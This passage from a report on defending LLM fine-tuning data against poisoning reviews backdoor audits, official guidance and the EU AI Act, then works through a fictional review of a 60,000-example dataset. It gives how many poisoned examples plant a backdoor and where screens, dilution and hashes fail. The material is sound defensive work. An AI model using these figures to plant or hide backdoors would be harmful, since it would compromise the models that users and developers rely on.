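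The audit depends heavily on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the attacked task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. Testing every task instead of three wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The audit was also less accurate when the clean training data covered more tasks. In a smaller set of 12 poisoned models, it identified the right task for eight when there were 20 clean tasks, but for at most two when there were 40 or 100. Expanding the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to eight, but more than tripled the cost of generating responses. A general-purpose chatbot learns many tasks, so its developer would probably need the longer shortlist.

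If an audit recovers the text an attacker planted, the developer can also search the training set for that text and trace it to the accounts that submitted it. In 72 of the models, the attacker had planted a fixed name or sentence, and the audit's first suggestion matched it exactly in 21 of them.

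## What official guidance asks for, and a worked review of one dataset

Few laws require developers to keep the records needed to trace planted text to an account. Governments have mostly published advice. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest data rules apply to only some developers.

*AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025) is joint advice from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages organisations to review the advice. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), from the US standards institute NIST, extends an existing framework for secure software to cover AI models. In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security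 Centre (2026) and seven foreign agencies revised their advice on AI supply chains. New Zealand's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NZ, also published this advice as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A code of practice helps providers of general-purpose models comply.

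| Document | Binding? | Who it concerns | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA data security guidance | No | Mainly organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and US federal agencies | Published May 2025 |
| Guidance by Booth and colleagues | Voluntary for private companies | Developers and buyers of AI models and systems | Published July 2024 |
| Supply-chain guidance from NCSC-NZ and partners | No | Organisations that develop or use AI | Revised March 2026 |
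| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Yes | Providers of general-purpose models | From August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Providers that sign it | Published July 2025 |

### What the agencies recommend

The NSA and its partners give the most detailed instructions. A developer should check a dataset before accepting it, sign it on arrival and store it in a database where people can add entries but not overwrite them. Anyone who revises the data should sign the new version. The agencies explicitly include fine-tuning data and human feedback. When a training run begins, the developer should verify the database's certificate. If that check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

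The agencies also discuss websites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before a copy is made and get it into the dataset before anyone reverses it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them before the site publishes a copy. A volunteer project like OpenAssistant could do the same before exporting its data.

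Some of the advice fits poorly with later evidence. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data helped little unless it came after the poisoned examples, so a developer who relies on this advice would also need to control the order of the training data.

The agencies' method for recognising an attack in a deployed system has a similar weakness. They associate gradual changes in performance with data drift (a slow change in the system's inputs) and abrupt changes with an attack. But a model with a backdoor may show no change until someone uses the trigger.

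Booth and colleagues added a practice to NIST's software framework for confirming the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before use. They rate checking data for poisoning and tampering as a high priority and tracking provenance as a medium one. For a team with little time, it makes more sense to put provenance first, because screens often miss carefully written poisoned examples, while storing a contributor code takes little work and makes even a weak screen more useful.

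They also recommend documenting which data has no known origin, retesting a model when the developer adds a new source, and deciding in advance when to return to an earlier version. They call their guidance a starting point and not a checklist, and leave each organisation to choose its own thresholds.

NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend quarantining outside data on an isolated system until it has passed automated tests. They warn that a matching hash does not rule out changes made before the source published the data. They also claim that earlier joint reporting "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data. The 2025 guidance does say so, but it cites research on methods and costs rather than a particular attack.

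None of these three documents recommends limiting how much one person can contribute. The NSA and its partners come closest by proposing signed records so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". But these records are meant to detect tampering with the database, and a contractor can write 50 poisoned examples under her own account without tampering with it.

NIST is preparing more specific guidance that adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In January, NIST (2026) outlined volumes on adapting generative AI and on security for AI developers, with final versions of the whole series due in 2027 if resources allow. It planned to release the first drafts, on its method and on predictive AI, by the end of June. On 20 October, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the outline. NIST had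 just renamed the project because a September executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its data in a way that suits the system's purpose. The provider must consider where the data came from and how it was collected, labelled and cleaned, and must make it as free of errors as possible. The July 2026 amendments deleted a different paragraph and changed some cross-references, but the amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, keeps these duties.

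The article does not mention poisoning or individual contributors. Its accuracy standard would not exclude every poisoned example, because some poisoned examples in the 2023 instruction-tuning experiments were correctly labeled and contained no errors.

Article 15, which covers accuracy and cybersecurity, requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data (data poisoning). It doesn't specify a contributor cap or a screening method, so a provider would have to justify its own choice.

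Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document the type and origin of their training data and how they curated it, and to publish a summary of the content. The code of practice includes a form for the technical documentation. A provider can describe its data at this level without recording which contractor wrote which example, so the documentation may help a regulator ask about a supplier without helping an engineer find other examples from a malicious account.

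### What a contract can add

A developer can ask for more in its contracts with suppliers. The rules revealed by reporting on OpenAI's contractors mainly protect quality. Mercor's ban on using language models, for instance, wouldn't stop someone from writing a malicious answer by hand.

NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend that customers identify subcontractors, agree early on who is responsible for what, and make sure suppliers report incidents when they discover them. The NSA and its partners add that customers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that has never checked its data for poisoning can sign it truthfully.

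A more useful contract would name the evidence the supplier must provide. It could require a contributor code and submission time for every example, a hash computed after the last quality check, and access to original submissions the customer chooses at random. The customer could then test some of the supplier's claims itself.

### An example dataset of 60,000

Suppose a company is fine-tuning an assistant to help people with bills, letters and household problems. Its dataset has 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. A supplier's 300 contractors wrote 30,000 of them, and 1,500 volunteers wrote 15,000. Another 10,000 come from 8,000 users' chats with the company's existing model. The last 5,000 come from a public dataset that doesn't identify its contributors.

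The company and its figures are fictional, and the thresholds are examples, not recommended limits. The table gives effort in working days for one person.

| Step | Pass condition | Person responsible | Effort | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake record | Every example has a source, a date and a contributor code, or an explicit "unknown" | Data manager | 3 days | A contributor who lied about using a chatbot |
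| 2. Hash check | Every file matches the hash recorded at its source | Security engineer | Half a day | A change made before the first hash |
| 3. Contributor limits | No more than 200 examples per contractor, 20 per volunteer and 5 per user | Data manager | 1 day | One person with several accounts |
| 4. Screening by source | The team has listed every flag and every contributor with an unusual number of them | Data scientist | 2 days | Well-written poison spread over many accounts |
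| 5. Human reading | Readers have resolved every flag and found no malicious pattern in the remaining data | Lead reader, with a second reader | 5 days | An example that looks reasonable by itself |
| 6. Test runs | Leaving out a source doesn't improve a safety score by more than normal variation | Training engineer | 2 days, plus 30 hours on a server | Poison that appears in two sources |
| 7. Written approval | Every failed check has a signed decision | Security lead who did not collect or buy the data | Half a day | A mistake in the evidence the approver receives |
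| 8. Frozen manifest | The training files match the approved list exactly | Security engineer | Half a day | Compromised training software |
| 9. Removal plan | In a rehearsal, staff find one contributor's examples and the affected models within a day | Product manager | 1.5 days | Copies of the model that customers have downloaded |

The whole review takes 16 working days, which comes to $16,000 in labour at an assumed $1,000 a day. By the earlier cost comparison, with a possible loss of $20 million, the review would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of poisoning by 0.08 percentage points.

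### Intake, hashes and limits

The data manager starts with the minimum record for each source and example. She finds that 600 of the supplier's examples have no contributor code. The supplier provides 400 of the missing codes, and she quarantines the other 200 examples. For the public dataset she enters "unknown" as the contributor. She records two origins for each user chat, the user for the question and the company's model for the answer.

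The volunteer site needed an extra precaution, so the company stopped accepting new work there a week before the export and used the time to review late submissions. This prevented an attacker from adding anything just before the export, though one could still have contributed earlier.

The supplier's files match its signed manifest. The public dataset doesn't match the hash an engineer recorded when the team chose it, because the publisher has since released a version with 40 changed answers. The changes may be harmless corrections, but the security engineer downloads the original version, which does match, so the team knows it is reviewing the data it selected.

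For the contributor limits, the company uses the rough formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results. In a dataset of 60,000, the formula gives these success rates for a simple backdoor:

| Poisoned examples | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | Under 1% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 76% |

A user who submits the maximum of five examples is therefore unlikely to plant such a backdoor alone, but a volunteer who submits 20 has about an even chance. Lowering the volunteers' limit to ten would mean discarding much of the work of the most active ones, so the company keeps the limit at 20 and reads more of their examples.

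A limit of 200 examples per contractor gives almost no protection against a backdoor. The company partly compensates by asking the supplier to verify identities and by limiting each contractor to 20 examples on any one subject.

The limits remove 300 examples from contractors, 500 from volunteers and 500 from users. A script chooses at random which of a person's examples to keep, because a contributor who knew a fixed rule, such as "keep the first 20", could put bad examples where the rule would keep them. Including the 200 that had no code, the company has set aside 1,500 examples, and 58,500 remain. The company can't apply a limit to the public dataset, so that source fails the third step.

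### Screening and reading

The data scientist screens each source separately. Volunteers write less formally than contractors, so if all the examples were ranked together by how unusual they looked, the top of the list might be mostly volunteers' work. He counts repeated text, then flags the 2% of examples in each source that look most unusual. This produces 1,170 flags, 590 of them in the supplier's data.

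Next he counts the flags for each contributor. One contractor has 14 flags on 160 examples, when about three would be normal. The earlier formula for comparing contributors gives her a z-score of 6.1, far above the company's illustrative threshold of 3.

The same formula is misleading for people who submitted only a few examples. If the screen flags 2% of clean examples at random, about 16 of every 1,000 honest volunteers with ten examples will have at least two flags. Two flags give a z-score of about 4, so all 16 would look suspicious. The data scientist therefore uses the score only for people with at least 50 examples. He groups the other volunteers and users by subject and by the week they joined, which may reveal several accounts working together.

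Two readers then each check all 1,170 flagged examples and another 1,200 chosen at random, 300 from each source. They spend about 30 seconds on each example instead of ten, because they also look at what else the same person wrote. Each reader needs about two and a half days.

Equal samples give better coverage of the smaller sources. If a source contained 50 poisoned examples and a reader could recognise all of them, 300 random examples would include at least one with these probabilities:

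| Source | Examples left | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 29,500 | 40% |
| Volunteers | 14,500 | 65% |
| User chats | 9,500 | 79% |
| Public dataset | 5,000 | 95% |

To reach 95% for the supplier, each reader would have to check about 1,770 of its examples, which would take nearly 15 hours. The company chooses not to do this because it has identity checks and contributor codes for the supplier but has neither for the public dataset.

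Readers won't recognise every bad example, so the company also tests them. It hides 20 bad examples in their reading, and they find 12. If they recognise real poison equally well, the 40% chance of catching any in the supplier's data falls to 26%. The company has to keep the test examples out of the training files so that it doesn't poison its own model.

When the readers look at all of the suspicious contractor's work at once, they notice that 18 of her 20 answers about overdue bills recommend the same lender. Each answer seems reasonable by itself. The readers can't tell whether she has a financial interest in the lender or simply used it and liked it, but the data is unsuitable either way. The company quarantines all 160 of her examples and asks the supplier whether any other account shares her payment details. That leaves 58,340 examples.

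### Small test runs

The training engineer fine-tunes a small model on all four sources, then on four mixtures that each leave out one source. She runs each of these five configurations three times, for a total of 15 two-hour runs. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend a similar comparison between models trained on different subsets, but caution that it may be impractical where the risk is low.

She scores the models on ordinary household questions and on how often they refuse dangerous requests. Because of what the readers found, she also counts how often the models recommend a particular company. Leaving out any one source barely changes the safety scores, so all four pass.

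| Source left out | Average score on household questions |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0 |
| Supplier | 61.4 |
| Volunteers | 69.1 |
| User chats | 70.7 |
| Public dataset | 71.9 |

Repeated runs on the same mixture differ by up to 0.6 points, so the public dataset has no measurable effect. The large drop without the supplier's data is harder to interpret, because that mixture has only about half as much data.

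A comparison like this can fail when two sources contain the same poisoned data. If the public dataset had copied messages from the volunteer site, for example, a model trained without one of them would still be trained on the poisoned messages in the other. The data scientist checked for duplicates across sources before the runs and recorded where each copy came from before removing any.

### The approval rule

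Booth and colleagues recommend that a qualified person who did not help design a piece of software should review its design. The company applies the same idea to its data. The approver is the security lead, who did not collect or buy any of it and has no bonus that depends on the release date.

She allows a source that fails a check into training only if it measurably improves the model and the company adds a safeguard for the weakness. The public dataset has no contributor limit and produced no improvement, so she rejects it. If it had raised the score by five points, she could have accepted it, provided the company replaced the answers and readers checked all 5,000 questions.

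She approves the other three sources, which contain 53,340 examples. The team doesn't need to repeat the test runs, because the three models trained without the public dataset used exactly this mixture.

The written approval lists the remaining weaknesses, including the volunteers' limit of 20 and the eight test examples the readers missed. It covers one version of the data and one training run. If an engineer adds a late delivery the following week, the new examples must go through the same steps. An urgent exception needs a second signature and an expiry date.

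The approver depends on other people's evidence, so a wrong figure in the screening summary could mislead her. She therefore picks ten examples herself and traces each one to the original submission. This takes less than an hour and would expose widespread errors in the records, but probably not an isolated one.

### Freezing the data

The company converts the approved examples to tokens, hashes the resulting files and signs a manifest that lists them. The training software fetches the files by hash and stops if one doesn't match. The security engineer also stores the starting model, the training settings and the order of the examples.

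The company keeps the 6,660 rejected examples for a year on an isolated system that the training software can't reach. The NSA and its partners advise against storing suspicious data, but Booth and colleagues point out that examining data afterwards can help to explain a fault. If another contractor starts recommending the same loan company, the readers can compare the two sets of answers.

### Removal and retraining

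Suppose that four months after release, the supplier reports that someone had taken over a contractor's account. The product manager looks up the contractor's code and finds 90 examples in the training data. The training records show which models used them.

Under the plan, if readers find only a few careless errors, the company corrects the data and waits for the next planned training run. If they find ten or more examples that encourage the same harmful behaviour, or clear evidence of intent, the company withdraws the model that day. The threshold of ten comes from the same rough formula, which covers only simple backdoors, so the product manager can also act on fewer examples.

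Returning to the previous model helps only if that model wasn't trained on examples from the same account. If the contractor had worked for the supplier for two years, the last three models might all have been trained on her examples. The plan therefore names the most recent model that does not depend on this supplier, even though its answers are worse.

Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue by other means. For this company, that could mean sending urgent questions to staff while the assistant is offline. The plan names a person who can make that decision at a weekend, and a deputy.

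To retrain, the company removes all 90 examples, creates a new manifest and starts again from the model it had before fine-tuning. Continuing from the affected model would be quicker, but further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The company allows two days for training and three for tests. The approver signs again, but the readers don't have to recheck unchanged examples.

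The company rehearses the search before release by picking a volunteer at random and timing how long it takes to find that person's examples. The first attempt takes three days because a cleaning script had dropped the contributor codes from one file. After the team repairs the script, the search takes 20 minutes. The company can use the same search when a volunteer asks it to remove their work.

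### A version for a small team

A team of three can't spend 16 days on each dataset. They could do a reduced review of the same 60,000 examples in two working days by leaving out the public dataset at the start and relying mainly on scripts.

| Step | Lighter version | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intake record | Keep the source, date and contributor code, and exclude examples without a code | 3 hours |
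| Hash check | Save the original files and compare their hashes with the supplier's | 1 hour |
| Contributor limits | Apply the same limits with a script | 1 hour |
| Screening | Count repeated text and look for unusually frequent names and web addresses | 2 hours |
| Human reading | Read 50 random examples from each of the three sources, and ten from each of the 20 most active contributors | 3 hours |
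| Test runs | Compare one model trained on everything with one trained without the least trusted source | 2 hours, plus 4 on a server |
| Approval | Ask the person who did least of the collecting to review a one-page summary | 1 hour |
| Frozen manifest | Hash the final files and make them read-only | 1 hour |
| Removal plan | Keep the previous model and practise finding one contributor's work | 2 hours |

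This version is much weaker at finding poison. If the supplier's 30,000 examples contained 50 poisoned ones, a random sample of 50 would have only an 8% chance of including any. A single pair of test runs would also reveal only large differences, because the team couldn't tell a small one from chance.

It keeps the controls that take the least time, which are contributor codes, limits, hashes and an earlier model to return to. NCSC-NZ and its partners say prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks, and a small team has particular reason to follow that advice. If the team needs to save more time, it could leave out the user chats, which made up a sixth of the original data but added little more than a point to the score in the test runs.

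Independent approval is the hardest step to reproduce, since all three people may have helped collect the data. They could divide the work so that each approves a source that someone else collected. A friendly company could also lend a reviewer for an afternoon, if the contracts and privacy terms allow an outsider to see the examples.
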